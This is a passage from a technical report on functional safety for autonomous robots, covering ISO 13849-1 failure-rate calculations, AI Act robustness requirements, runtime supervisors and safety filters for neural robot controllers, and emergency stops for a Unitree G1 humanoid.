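- Category 4 also survives any single fault, and either detects it by the next time the stop is needed or withstands a build-up of undetected faults. It can reach PL e too.

In category 2, tests normally have to run at least 100 times as often as the stop is needed. If people step in front of the vehicle 20 times an hour, that means 2,000 tests an hour, or one every 1.8 s. A scanner that tests itself on every sweep easily meets this rate, but testing a relay at the start of each shift is far too infrequent. Alternatively, the vehicle can run the test at the moment the stop is needed, provided it can still reach a safe state before anyone is hurt.

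The calculation accounts for the lifetime of the parts through the mean time to dangerous failure, or MTTFD, which the standard normally caps at 100 years per channel. An MTTFD of 100 years means that about one channel in a hundred fails dangerously each year, a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, not that the parts last a century. This rate explains why even an excellent single channel without tests reaches only PL c.

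For parts that wear out, manufacturers give the number of switching cycles after which 10 per cent have failed, and this has to be converted to an MTTFD. Suppose a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that cuts the motor current, has a figure of 500,000 cycles, and half of its failures are dangerous. Ten per cent will have failed dangerously after a million cycles. If the vehicle stops 20 times an hour, 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, the contactor switches 96,000 times a year. Its MTTFD is a million divided by a tenth of 96,000, or 104 years. But it reaches a million cycles after 10.4 years, and the operator must then replace it to keep the rating. An overcautious detector that doubles the number of stops halves both figures, so needless stops make the contactor less reliable as well as wasting time.

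Replacement matters because the usual models assume a constant failure rate, but a contactor's failure rate rises as it wears. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft ISO report on these calculations, therefore tells users to verify that the assumption fits their own system.

The value of a second channel depends on diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that tests detect. A vehicle might have two independent channels, each with a one per cent chance of failing in a year. If tests catch every failure and someone repairs it within the year, both channels fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. Without tests, a failed channel can go unnoticed while the other still works. After ten years, roughly one channel in ten has failed, and roughly one vehicle in a hundred has lost both.

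The 2023 edition is stricter about how often such tests must happen. DGUV explains that if the system compares two signals in normal use, without test pulses, coverage of 99 per cent may require a comparison at least once a month. A comparison less than once a year may not count towards coverage at all. If nobody ever presses an emergency button, for example, the comparison never takes place.

Common-cause failure, in which a single cause such as heat destroys both channels at once, limits the benefit further. Designers score their precautions, such as physical separation and different technologies, and need at least 65 points. If one failure in ten still hits both channels, the pair in the example fails about once in 1,000 years from common causes alone. That is ten times as often as from two independent failures, so a third identical channel would add little. Moving one of the two away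 from the heat would help more.

### The Siemens reference, and a fleet of 10,000 robots

Ding and colleagues reproduce a worked example that Siemens published for an emergency stop. In the example, a button with two contacts detects the command, a safety controller evaluates it, and two contactors cut the power. The humanoid in their cell has no contactors, so they use the example only to show how the method works.

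| Part of the stop | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: emergency button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The parts work in series, so their rates add up. Both totals lie well within PL e and SIL 3. The weakest part is the controller under ISO 13849-1, with two thirds of the total, but the pair of contactors under IEC 62061, where their rate is five times as high as under ISO 13849-1. The hardware is the same, so the difference comes from the models, including a cautious assumption in IEC 62061 that a tenth of failures affect both channels. A PFHD is therefore good enough to tell PL d from PL e, but its second digit is not a sound basis for choosing between two products.

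Ten thousand robots that run all year accumulate 87.6 million hours. At 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would have about 0.6 dangerous failures a year. With the IEC 62061 figure, it would have 1.1 a year, and if the stops only just met PL d, about 88.

A dangerous failure leads to an accident only if somebody needs the stop before anyone notices the failure. How likely that is depends on the stop. A failed emergency button may go unnoticed for months and do no harm, because the scanner still protects people. If the scanner's stop fails on a vehicle that meets 20 people an hour, the vehicle will meet the next person in about three minutes. Two stops with the same PFHD can therefore lead to very different numbers of injuries.

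The vehicle's protective stop would also have a higher rate of dangerous failures than the Siemens button. Suppose its scanner is rated PL d, with 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and its controller and contactors are those of the Siemens example. The total is 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the scanner accounts for more than 90 per cent of it. The fleet would have between seven and eight dangerous failures a year. The stop can be rated no higher than PL d, even though the total is low enough for PL e, because Hauke and colleagues explain that a system can never have a higher level than its lowest-rated part. The scanner's rating also reflects the care that went into its software and design, which a low total does not improve.

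If several parts each just reach PL d, their failure rates can add up to more than 10⁻⁶ per hour, which lowers the whole stop to PL c. Where the individual rates are unknown, the standard allows a rough count in which up to three parts at PL d still give PL d, and four or more give PL c.

### What the failure rates leave out

The Siemens total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ covers the system only up to the contactors. The warehouse vehicle's brakes still have to close after the contactors open, and the total doesn't account for worn linings. Hauke and colleagues give a general rule that the calculation covers the control system up to the switch or valve that controls the power, and normally not the motor or cylinder behind it. Machines that gravity or another outside force could still move need an extra safeguard, such as the second brake on a vertical axis, and a vehicle that is already rolling should have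 one too.

Design errors are a more serious omission. Random part failures affect one vehicle at a time. But suppose an engineer raises the top speed from 1.5 to 2 m/s in a software update and forgets to enlarge the scanner zone. The closing distance grows from 3.0 to 4.3 m, and all 10,000 vehicles begin to stop too late on the same day, although every part works. The estimate of 0.6 failures a year does not account for such errors. Hauke and colleagues call these failures systematic. They include errors in the specification, the production process and the choice of environment, and only a change to the design or the procedures removes them. Hauke and colleagues question the value of even the best failure figures if the designer has overlooked the basics.

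Programs do not wear out, so nobody can derive a PFHD for their errors from the wear of parts. ISO 13849-1 instead prescribes how to develop the software: a written specification, reviews and tests at each stage, and stricter measures for higher performance levels. The 2023 edition added an explicit requirement for a functional safety plan that covers all of this. These measures make errors rarer, but they provide no number to add to the 7.35 × 10⁻⁹. Running the same program twice on one computer doesn't help much either, because a single hardware fault can usually disable both copies, as Hauke and colleagues point out.

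According to DGUV, the software chapter contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. This is a large gap for the version of the vehicle that recognises people with a neural network. Even if the computer and the camera have acceptably low failure rates, the network can still mistake a crouching worker for a cardboard box without anything having failed in the sense of ISO 13849-1.

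ISO 21448 deals with hazards of this kind, which arise from the limits of a function that works as designed. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, so it does not apply directly to a warehouse, but the problem is the same. As a rough calculation, if the network fails to recognise one person in 1,000 throughout an encounter, and the vehicle meets 20 people an hour, the network misses one person every 50 hours. That is a rate of 2 × 10⁻² per hour, or 20,000 times the upper limit for PL d. To get below that limit, the network would have to miss fewer than one person in 20 million, which would be hard to confirm by testing.

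The comparison somewhat overstates the danger from the network, because many of the people it misses would step aside, and because it will probably recognise the next person, whereas a failed scanner misses everyone until somebody repairs it. But even if only one miss in 100 led to a collision, the rate would still be 200 times the limit. A maker who quotes the computer's PFHD as the reliability of the whole stop therefore leaves out nearly all of the risk. This is another reason to keep a certified scanner as the main protection.

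### A legal duty without a number

Article 15 of the AI Act, which since the Omnibus applies to most robots only indirectly, requires robustness but sets no figure for it. An engineer therefore cannot check compliance by comparing a calculated failure rate with a set limit, as is possible for PL d. Two papers by legal and technical researchers examine the consequences.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) address an apparent contradiction between one paragraph of the article, which requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, and another, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". They read the second phrase as an explanation of the first. On its own, this reading would set a very strict standard, since almost any system could be made a little more resilient with more effort or expense. But they also point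 to other articles of the Act, under which the provider takes account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balances the requirements against each other, and may leave an acceptable residual risk. Their reading is sensible, though it replaces the question of what is "appropriate" with the question of what is "acceptable". It also means the required level rises as the technology improves, so a detector that was good enough at launch may not remain so.

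The Act also requires consistent performance but does not define it. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could serve as a measure, but note that some variation is unavoidable and that the tolerable amount depends on the context. Low variance would be a poor criterion by itself, because a network that misses one person in ten every month would meet it.

They also warn that the choice of metric can make a system look more robust than it is. Researchers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy between normal and disturbed conditions. Suppose the vehicle's network recognises 99.9 per cent of people in good light and 99.5 per cent in dim light. The drop of 0.4 percentage points sounds harmless, but the number of people the network misses has risen from one to five in 1,000. Article 15 does not determine which of these figures the maker has to report.

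Nolte and colleagues interpret the Act as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results, as is also done in machine safety. For the Siemens stop, the three figures can simply be added, because all are rates per hour. A camera's failure rate per hour cannot be combined with a network's miss rate per person until somebody estimates how many people the vehicle meets per hour. That number depends more on the warehouse than on the vehicle, so the maker may not know it.

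Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Lost in Vagueness*. They find that the robustness rules provide no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, and that the planned standards do not yet fill the gap. When they wrote, Europe had adopted only one international standards document on robustness, which only surveys the available methods and covers only neural networks. They fear that each provider will therefore interpret the duty as it likes.

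However, they do not propose one threshold for everything. They argue that a claim of robustness has no meaning until the provider specifies which aspect of performance must remain stable and which disturbances it must withstand. They compare two networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, with deliberately manipulated images. The second, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, was trained on patients in China and tested on patients in the United States. Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a network would pass the other. The warehouse vehicle would need its own tests, with dim light, high-visibility clothing and people half hidden by racks.

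Tamponi and colleagues therefore want general standards for principles and vocabulary, more detailed standards for each field beneath them, and a shared collection of test methods that providers can add to. Machinery standards already have such layers, a good precedent that they do not mention. ISO 12100 gives general principles, ISO 13849-1 and ISO 13855 each cover one aspect of safety for all machines, and standards such as ISO 3691-4 cover one type of machine and take precedence over the others where they differ.

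The precedent also suggests that the number is missing more because of the supporting standards than because of the Act. The Machinery Regulation contains no failure rate for a safe stop either, and engineers take theirs from ISO 13849-1. Robot makers lack a standard that sets how often a network may miss a person, in which conditions, and how to combine that rate with the hardware's failure rate. Until one exists, a maker can at least report the two rates separately and state how many encounters per hour the network's rate assumes.

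## Supervising robots controlled by learned models

No standard sets how often a neural network may miss a person, but robot makers can often work without such a limit. They leave the network without a reliability rating and add a supervisor simple enough for engineers to verify by the usual methods. The supervisor checks the network's commands and overrides any that could injure someone. This works well when the supervisor needs only an easy measurement, such as the distance to a wall, and much less well when it has to recognise the hazard in a camera image.

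### Why a neural controller gets no performance level

The computer that runs a neural network has a failure rate like any other computer. But it is hard to achieve a performance level for the network itself, because the prescribed software process depends on a written specification.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the draft of technical report TR 5469, lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI. Nobody writes down in advance which patterns of pixels make up a person. Developers supply examples, and training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers fit those examples. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can check a line such as "brake if the distance is below 1.08 m" against the specification, but no single weight in a network corresponds to such a rule.

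The draft also lists the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another. If the warehouse vehicle's network fails to detect crouching workers, its developers can retrain it with more pictures of them, but the new weights may also change how the vehicle reacts to standing workers. After each correction, the developers therefore cannot be sure that earlier test results still hold.

Testing cannot easily fill the gap. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a stop meets the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a maker needs about three million hours of realistic operation without such a failure. That would take one vehicle 342 years of continuous operation. A thousand vehicles could do it in four months, but they would be driving among people before anyone knew whether they were safe. The test would also have to start again whenever the network was retrained.

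### Switching to the fallback in time

The best-known form of supervision is the Simplex architecture. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) credits it with pioneering the idea that a dependable controller can override a more capable but less verified one. The capable controller does the robot's normal work, the dependable controller is a fallback that only has to bring the robot to a safe state, and a switching rule determines which is in charge. Engineers call this and similar designs runtime assurance because the evidence of safety comes from checks during operation.

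Suppose a neural network drives the warehouse vehicle and the spring brakes serve as the fallback. Ten times a second, the following happens:

1. The network proposes a speed and a direction.
2. The supervisor calculates where the vehicle would be at the next check if it carried out the command.
3. The supervisor calculates whether the brakes could still stop the vehicle in time from there.
4. If they could, the command goes through. If not, the supervisor closes the brakes.

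The design depends on the third step, because the switch has to happen while the fallback can still work. At 1.5 m/s the vehicle needs 1.08 m to stop, including the distance it covers in the 0.22 s before the brakes act, and it travels another 0.15 m between checks. The supervisor must therefore intervene once a wall is less than 1.23 m away. If it intervened only at 1 m, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 0.5 m/s, even though the brakes and the supervisor had both worked as designed.

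Engineers have to verify the fallback for every situation where the switch might happen. If a heavy load or a wet floor makes the brakes 20 per cent weaker, the threshold rises to 1.42 m. Some robots need a more complex fallback than a brake. A humanoid in mid-stride, for example, needs one that can keep it balanced.

The switching rule also has to specify when the network regains control. If this happened as soon as the vehicle slowed, the network might repeat the command that caused the intervention, and the vehicle would lurch toward the wall in short bursts. The supervisor can prevent this by waiting for a larger margin or a manual reset before returning control.

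The main advantage of Simplex is that its safety argument does not depend on the network. Developers can retrain the network without verifying the supervisor again, as long as the brakes, the top speed and the sensors stay the same.

### Capping the speed near a wall

Simplex replaces the network's command entirely, which makes for abrupt stops. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that expresses the robot's distance from danger as a single number, h. The filter allows a command only if it satisfies this condition:

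dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

- **h** is the safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit.
- **dh/dt** is the rate at which the command would change the margin. It is negative when the robot moves toward danger.
- **γ** (gamma) is a positive constant that the designer chooses. It sets how fast the robot may use up its margin.

A robot with a large margin may approach the danger quickly, but the permitted rate of approach falls as the margin shrinks. At h = 0 the margin may not shrink any further, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there, provided it can physically carry out the filtered commands.

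For the warehouse vehicle, let h be the distance to a line 20 cm in front of the wall. When the vehicle drives toward the line at speed v, dh/dt is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ · h. With γ at 1 per second, the speed in metres per second may not exceed the distance to the line in metres. In the table, the network's requested speed stays at 1.5 m/s.

| Distance to the line | Speed after filtering | Distance the brakes would need |
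|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.08 m |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.08 m |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.55 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.19 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.03 m |

The brakes always need less distance than the vehicle has left, so Simplex can back up the filter. If the drive exceeds the cap, the spring brakes can still stop the vehicle before the line, as long as the supervisor detects the fault soon enough.

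If γ is too high, the vehicle can crash even though the formula is correct. With γ at 2, the vehicle could keep driving at 1.5 m/s until it was 0.75 m from the line. The cap would then require a deceleration of 3 m/s², twice what the vehicle can achieve. Even the spring brakes would need 1.08 m to stop it, and the wall would be only 0.95 m away. A value of 1 requires exactly the available 1.5 m/s² when braking starts and leaves nothing in reserve, so a careful designer would choose a lower value and accept that the vehicle slows down earlier.

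When there are several obstacles, or the arm has several joints, the filter typically searches in each cycle for the command closest to the network's output that satisfies the condition for every obstacle and joint.

### Tests with vision-language-action models

Several groups have recently put such filters behind vision-language-action models. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) defines the usual measures. The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot completes the task, the collision rate is the share in which it touches anything other than the target object, and the safe-success rate is the share in which it completes the task without a collision.

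*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) compared a filter that protects several links of the arm with no filter and with OSCBF, an existing filter that works on the joint torques.

| Filter | Collision rate | Success rate | Safe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| OSCBF | 49.0% | 65.2% | 41.9% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

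Without a filter, more than half of the successful runs included a collision, so the ordinary success rate is a poor measure of safety. The multi-link filter more than halved the collision rate without significantly changing the success rate. AEGIS, another filter, did nearly as well, with collisions in 35.7 per cent of runs and a safe-success rate of 44.9 per cent. But even with the best filter, more than one run in four included a collision, which is far too many if the arm relies on the filter to protect people.

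*VLPSA* (2026) tested a filter that covers the arm's whole body. In one group of simulated tasks, the filter nearly doubled safe success but reduced ordinary success. Some runs failed because the filter stopped the arm from touching the object it was supposed to pick up. The simulator also counted contact with simplified shapes that extend beyond the visible objects as collisions. Only 41 per cent of the collisions with the filter involved clear penetration of an object, compared with 89 per cent without it, so the raw collision rate understates the filter's benefit.

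*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained neural networks as safety filters, some to enforce a single rule and others to enforce any rule given in words. When the filters worked from images, collision rates on two tasks were still between 46 and 72 per cent, with intervention rates of 13 to 19 per cent. On another task, which required steps in a particular order, the intervention rates were 69 and 72 per cent, and the robot completed the task in 0 and 2 per cent of runs. The interventions may not have caused all of those failures, but a robot that needs correcting this often is of little use.

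Most of this evidence comes from simulation, which usually leaves out worn joints, dirty lenses and some hardware delays. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing filters than for estimating how often a real arm would hit someone.

### Missed people, unforeseen hazards and needless stops

The wall example assumes that the supervisor's distance measurement is accurate. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 30 cm, the vehicle rolls past the line and touches the wall at 0.1 m/s, which is harmless. If the sensor misses an obstacle altogether, the filter does not slow the vehicle, even if its formula is correct, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at full speed.

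Moving obstacles make this harder. In one test in *Your Model Already Knows*, obstacles crossed part of the workspace in 1.5 s, so the filter needed their updated positions at every step, 20 times a second. Gao and colleagues also note that a suitable target can become outdated before the robot acts on it. The supervisor should therefore check each movement against fresh measurements just before the robot makes it, instead of approving a long sequence in advance.

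Some researchers use learning to solve the perception problem. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a network to imitate a filter that has information the robot lacks in operation. The trained filter needs only the robot's own sensors, whereas the two filters it is compared with receive each person's exact position. This is much closer to real conditions, but the supervisor is now a neural network too, which brings back the verification problem that Simplex was meant to avoid.

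*Your Model Already Knows* instead uses a filter that reads the attention weights of the model it supervises. This saves computation and may help the filter distinguish the target from the obstacles, which *VLPSA* could not always do. But it also makes the filter depend on the model, so if the model mistakes a hand for the cup, the filter may treat the hand as the target and let the gripper close on it.

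The best reply to the perception objection is to use a simple sensor wherever one is good enough. A certified laser scanner measures distances without recognising objects, so it can protect people around the warehouse vehicle or at the edge of a robot cell. A learned filter can then reduce collisions with objects inside the cell. This arrangement fails when a person and a robot handle the same object, because a scanner cannot distinguish a cup from the hand reaching for it. The robot arm then has to be slow and weak enough that contact does no harm.

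Qin and colleagues tested their supervisor in 1,000 simulated trials of an arm on a mobile base. It blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised commands before the robot started, but missed 38.7 per cent of the violations that arose while the robot was moving. It detected 75.8 per cent of failures to achieve the intended result and 73.5 per cent of speed violations, but only 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person came too close.

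These numbers mostly reflect the simulation's settings, because the simulated detector succeeds with a preset probability and responds to people only in the environment marked as shared with humans. At the highest sensitivity it caught 96.4 per cent of all violations. Qin and colleagues chose lower sensitivity for some environments to limit false alarms, but their comparison of settings gives no false-alarm rate, so it does not show how many more false alarms the highest sensitivity would cause. A more useful finding is that two methods that checked commands only before execution missed every violation during the movement, such as a person walking into the workspace after the robot had started.

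A supervisor also protects only against hazards that somebody has specified. A filter that only keeps an arm clear of obstacles would let it pour water over a power socket, because pouring causes no collision. Thorough hazard analysis reduces the number of omissions but cannot guarantee that there are none. Limits on speed, force and workspace are a good supplement because they reduce the harm from many unlisted hazards; a speed limit, for example, keeps an arm from throwing a knife far even if no rule covers knives.

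Rules against particular actions are harder to apply to vision-language-action models because these models produce continuous movements. The supervisor in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* is designed for named actions such as "grasp object", each with a stated risk level. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest either limiting speeds and positions directly or having a planner issue named actions that learned controllers carry out.

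The objection about needless stops is strongest for supervisors that can only halt the robot. A filter that slows or redirects the arm avoids many of those halts, and the multi-link results suggest that it need not reduce productivity much. Accurate sensors also help prevent needless stops, because the supervisor needs a larger margin when it is less certain of a position. With 50 cm of uncertainty, the vehicle in the wall example would have to begin slowing down at 2 m instead of 1.5 m.

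The supervisor can also crash. If this happens in the design by Qin and colleagues, all actions halt by default, which suits the warehouse vehicle but not a robot that has to keep holding a patient. They acknowledge that this default can also cause failures and recommend redundancy and a watchdog for the supervisor.

### What the readiness survey found

Supervisors would matter less if the models detected faults and brought the robot to a safe state themselves. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) drew up 149 criteria for industrial use and examined 324 models that can adapt to many tasks or robots with little extra training. Several criteria concern failures, such as whether the system can distinguish a broken sensor from a danger in its surroundings, and whether it moves to a safe state by itself after a serious fault. A language model,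 GPT-5.1, judged each model against each criterion, based on the model's published paper.

| Group of criteria | Models that meet at least one | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the criteria on fault detection and safe recovery are in the safety and robustness groups. No safety criterion can have been met by more than 3.4 per cent of the models, or 11 models, and no robustness criterion by more than 17.2 per cent. One criterion requires a model to monitor safety continuously and react at once by stopping, slowing or replanning. Only one model met it, although 81 per cent of the papers contained relevant text. The best model overall, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12 per cent of all criteria and one of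 the 18 on safety.

GPT-5.1 had instructions to reject any criterion that a paper did not clearly support. When Kube and colleagues compared 447 of its decisions with an expert's, they found that it had missed 22.6 per cent of the criteria that the expert considered met. The true rates of criteria met are therefore probably somewhat higher, but errors of that size would not change the overall findings. The comparison covered only three models, and the expert found just one safety criterion met among them, so it is weak evidence of GPT-5.1's accuracy on safety.

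A robot can be safe even if the model controlling it scores low. The criteria cover the surrounding system as well as the model, but researchers who publish a model may not describe the scanner and safety controller that a factory would add. In a Simplex design, the model does not need its own way to recover safely. The survey is therefore better evidence that these models need outside supervision than that they cannot be used. Kube and colleagues recommend layered systems with separate, independently testable safety checks.

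### Standards for AI in safety functions

The final version of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and to help engineers design a safety function. Simplex belongs to the second group if its supervisor contains no AI. The report contains guidance but no requirements, so a maker cannot certify a robot against it.

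*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a paper on warning operators about gas leaks, summarises how the report classifies AI. Usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety function, to D, where the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. The three technology classes depend on whether engineers can use existing methods to develop and review the AI fully (class I), partly (class II) or not at all (class III).

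The vehicle's braking network would be at level A1 and probably in class II or III, the hardest combination to justify. A network that only drives the vehicle could be at level D, where the maker can use established measures to reduce the risk, if an independent controller enforces the speed limit and the stop. But if the network can change the scanner zone or delay the stop signal, it affects the safety function and no longer qualifies for level D.

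Machinery standards have mostly left out AI in safety functions. An ISO/IEC document on machine learning in machinery (2021) does not cover safety-related sensors and control systems that use AI, or AI that can act beyond specified limits.

The technical specification TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will cover the same three uses, and engineers will apply it together with existing functional-safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period for a committee draft of it on 11 April 2026. In October, the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as under development.

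Kindermann (2025), who takes part in that work and heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they had taken that risk. In the future, someone might have to explain why they had not used AI that could have prevented an accident. He wants AI developers to adopt the habits of safety engineering, such as managing requirements and versions and proving that a concept is valid. For now, both concerns favor using AI in a warehouse vehicle as an additional detector that can trigger a stop but cannot cancel one triggered by the certified scanner.

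Category 1 of Annex III to the AI Act covers biometrics, and none of the annex's eight areas covers robots as such. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* wrongly states that the Act classifies autonomous systems in physical environments as high-risk under category 1, so developers should not rely on the paper's legal section.

Qin and colleagues also match their supervisor's features to Articles 9, 12, 13, 14 and 15 of the Act. These articles now apply to most robots only indirectly, but the matching can still help a robot maker prepare for the machinery requirements due in 2028. The comparison does not show that a robot with such a supervisor would comply. Qin and colleagues say compliance also depends on the quality of the rules, validation in use and the organisation that runs the robot.

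## Stopping robots that fall when the power is cut

A supervisor can only be as good as the fallback it switches to. The warehouse vehicle's spring brakes are an excellent fallback, but a walking humanoid has nothing comparable. Without power it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its safe state is therefore a balanced stand, which requires working motors, sensors and software.

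Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap, because the usual methods for rating a stop assume a fail-passive machine. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 80 cm in a fall releases about 470 joules, more than the 340 joules of kinetic energy the 300 kg vehicle has at full speed.

### Why the robot cannot freeze in mid-step

A walking robot tips forward and catches itself with the next foot. A simplified model, which treats the robot as a single mass moving at constant height, gives the distance at which the foot has to land if the robot is to come to rest:

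d = v · √(h / g)

- **d** is how far ahead of its centre of mass the robot needs support.
- **v** is the speed of the centre of mass.
- **h** is the height of the centre of mass.
- **g** is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².

To stop without falling, a robot whose centre of mass is 70 cm above the ground needs support 8 cm ahead of that point at 0.3 m/s and 27 cm ahead at 1 m/s. The front of the foot it is standing on may reach 8 cm, but hardly any foot reaches 27 cm, so at the higher speed the robot has to take at least one more step. Roboticists call the place where the foot must land the capture point.

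How soon a walking robot can stop depends on the phase of its gait. With both feet on the ground, it has a long base of support and can slow down quickly. Ding and colleagues explain that while one leg is swinging, the robot generally can't freeze, and the controller has to place the foot first. If a step lasts half a second and the stop command arrives just after the foot lifts, a robot walking at 1 m/s may travel another 50 cm before it can brake properly. An emergency can happen at any point in the gait, so the safety distance has to allow for the worst phase.

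Braking too abruptly can itself make the robot fall, because the halt can disturb it more than its balance controller can correct. The designer has to find the fastest stop the robot can make without falling, and that will vary with speed, posture, load and floor.

### Where certification ends in the Siemens cell

In an August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues built as much of an emergency stop as they could from certified parts for the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, to find the point past which the stop could not be certified. Established methods cover everything up to and including the radio protocol. The stop message then reaches a software controller on the G1's computer, which signals the balancing program to halt. A conventional emergency stop would have two contactors at this point, with a known failure rate.

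Running the software controller on the robot gives the industrial network a standard interface to it. But the computer has no safety rating, and the balancing program is proprietary, with unknown behaviour under faults. A safety-rated computer would solve only the first problem. The balancing program is a harder problem because it has to work during the stop and for as long afterwards as the robot stands. Someone must attend to a standing humanoid before its battery runs out, whereas a spring brake will hold the warehouse vehicle for a week.

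All twelve communication-loss trials ended with the robot standing, after 0.5 to 1.3 s. Ding and colleagues write that this matches their timing budget, but the slowest trial exceeded it by about 0.1 s. The budget allows 192 ms of silence before the radio watchdog trips, up to 20 ms for reception and up to 1.0 s for the halt, a total of 1.21 s. No trial should exceed a true worst case, so either the halt can take longer than 1.0 s or another step is slower than assumed. Twelve trials are also weak evidence that the robot keeps its balance, because a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have a 7 per cent chance of passing them all.

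The test plan has eight scenarios, ideally with 20 to 30 trials each. The scenarios include people stepping through the light curtain while the robot walks, picks up a cube or puts it down. So far the researchers have reported outcomes only for communication loss. They leave the stopping-distance curve and the rate of needless stops to a follow-up study.

The timing matters most for the position of the light curtain. If the radio link uses its full 192 ms, the worst-case response time is about 1.27 s, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m. The curtain would therefore have to stand at least 2 m from the nearest point the robot can reach, before any allowance for reaching through it, but the whole cell measures only 3 by 1.5 m. A robot walking toward the curtain at 0.5 m/s could add up to 0.6 m, which the researchers limit by fixing its waypoints and speed. To calculate how far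 the robot advances, they multiply its speed by the entire response time and then add a braking distance, which counts the halt twice. This overestimates the distance, which is the safer error while the stopping behaviour is so poorly known.

Until someone can certify the robot's part of the chain, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the walking speed within the range where the robot can recover its balance. They also recommend treating any fault in the balancing program as a fall and physically protecting people from it. The G1 also stops when its own laser sensor detects an obstacle, but they leave this second stop out of the safety argument because nobody has established its reliability.

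### Predicting whether a stop would succeed

If some moments do not allow a safe stop, it would help to know which. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a runtime monitor to predict this for a G1. Three of the Siemens researchers took part, and the method is called PRISM. It gives each state of the robot, meaning its posture and motion at one instant, a value:

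V(x) = the probability that the fallback controller, if triggered in state x, reaches the target posture within a time limit without a safety violation on the way

A state is stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. Violations include falls, forbidden collisions and joints that exceed their limits. The target posture is a stable stand with both feet on the ground and the arms raised alongside the body. This is the robot's minimal risk condition, the term for the safe state of a machine that cannot simply halt on the spot. Whether a state is stoppable depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller makes more states stoppable.

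Testing this on hardware would mean knocking over an expensive robot thousands of times, so the labels come from simulation:

1. The real robot takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and releases it, while the researchers record its states. An augmented-reality headset shows them virtual surroundings, so that any collision happens only in the simulator.
2. They set the simulated robot to one of the recorded states and trigger the fallback controller.
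3. If the simulated robot falls or hits something, they label the state unsafe. If it reaches the target posture without incident, they label it safe.
4. A neural network learns to predict the label from the state.
5. The researchers collect more runs and sample most densely where the network made its largest errors.

The last step makes better use of the simulations. In a purely simulated test, a monitor built from 7,339 states chosen this way recognised 87.9 per cent of unsafe states. A monitor built from a similar number of evenly spaced states recognised 78.3 per cent, and one built from 12,564 evenly spaced states recognised 89.2 per cent.

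Sun and colleagues then tested monitors on five real runs that the networks had not seen.

| Training data | Labelled states | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 33 runs | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Evenly spaced, 33 runs | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Evenly spaced, 20 runs | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |

They see PRISM's lower score on safe states as welcome caution, since a false alarm does less harm than a wrecked robot. But anyone can make a monitor more cautious by moving its threshold. PRISM scored 0.8 points higher on unsafe states than the monitor trained on all the evenly spaced states, but 7.3 points lower on safe ones, so the evidence that it saves data is stronger than any evidence that it is more accurate. The test used states from the real G1 but labels from the simulator, so it doesn't show whether the real robot would have fallen.

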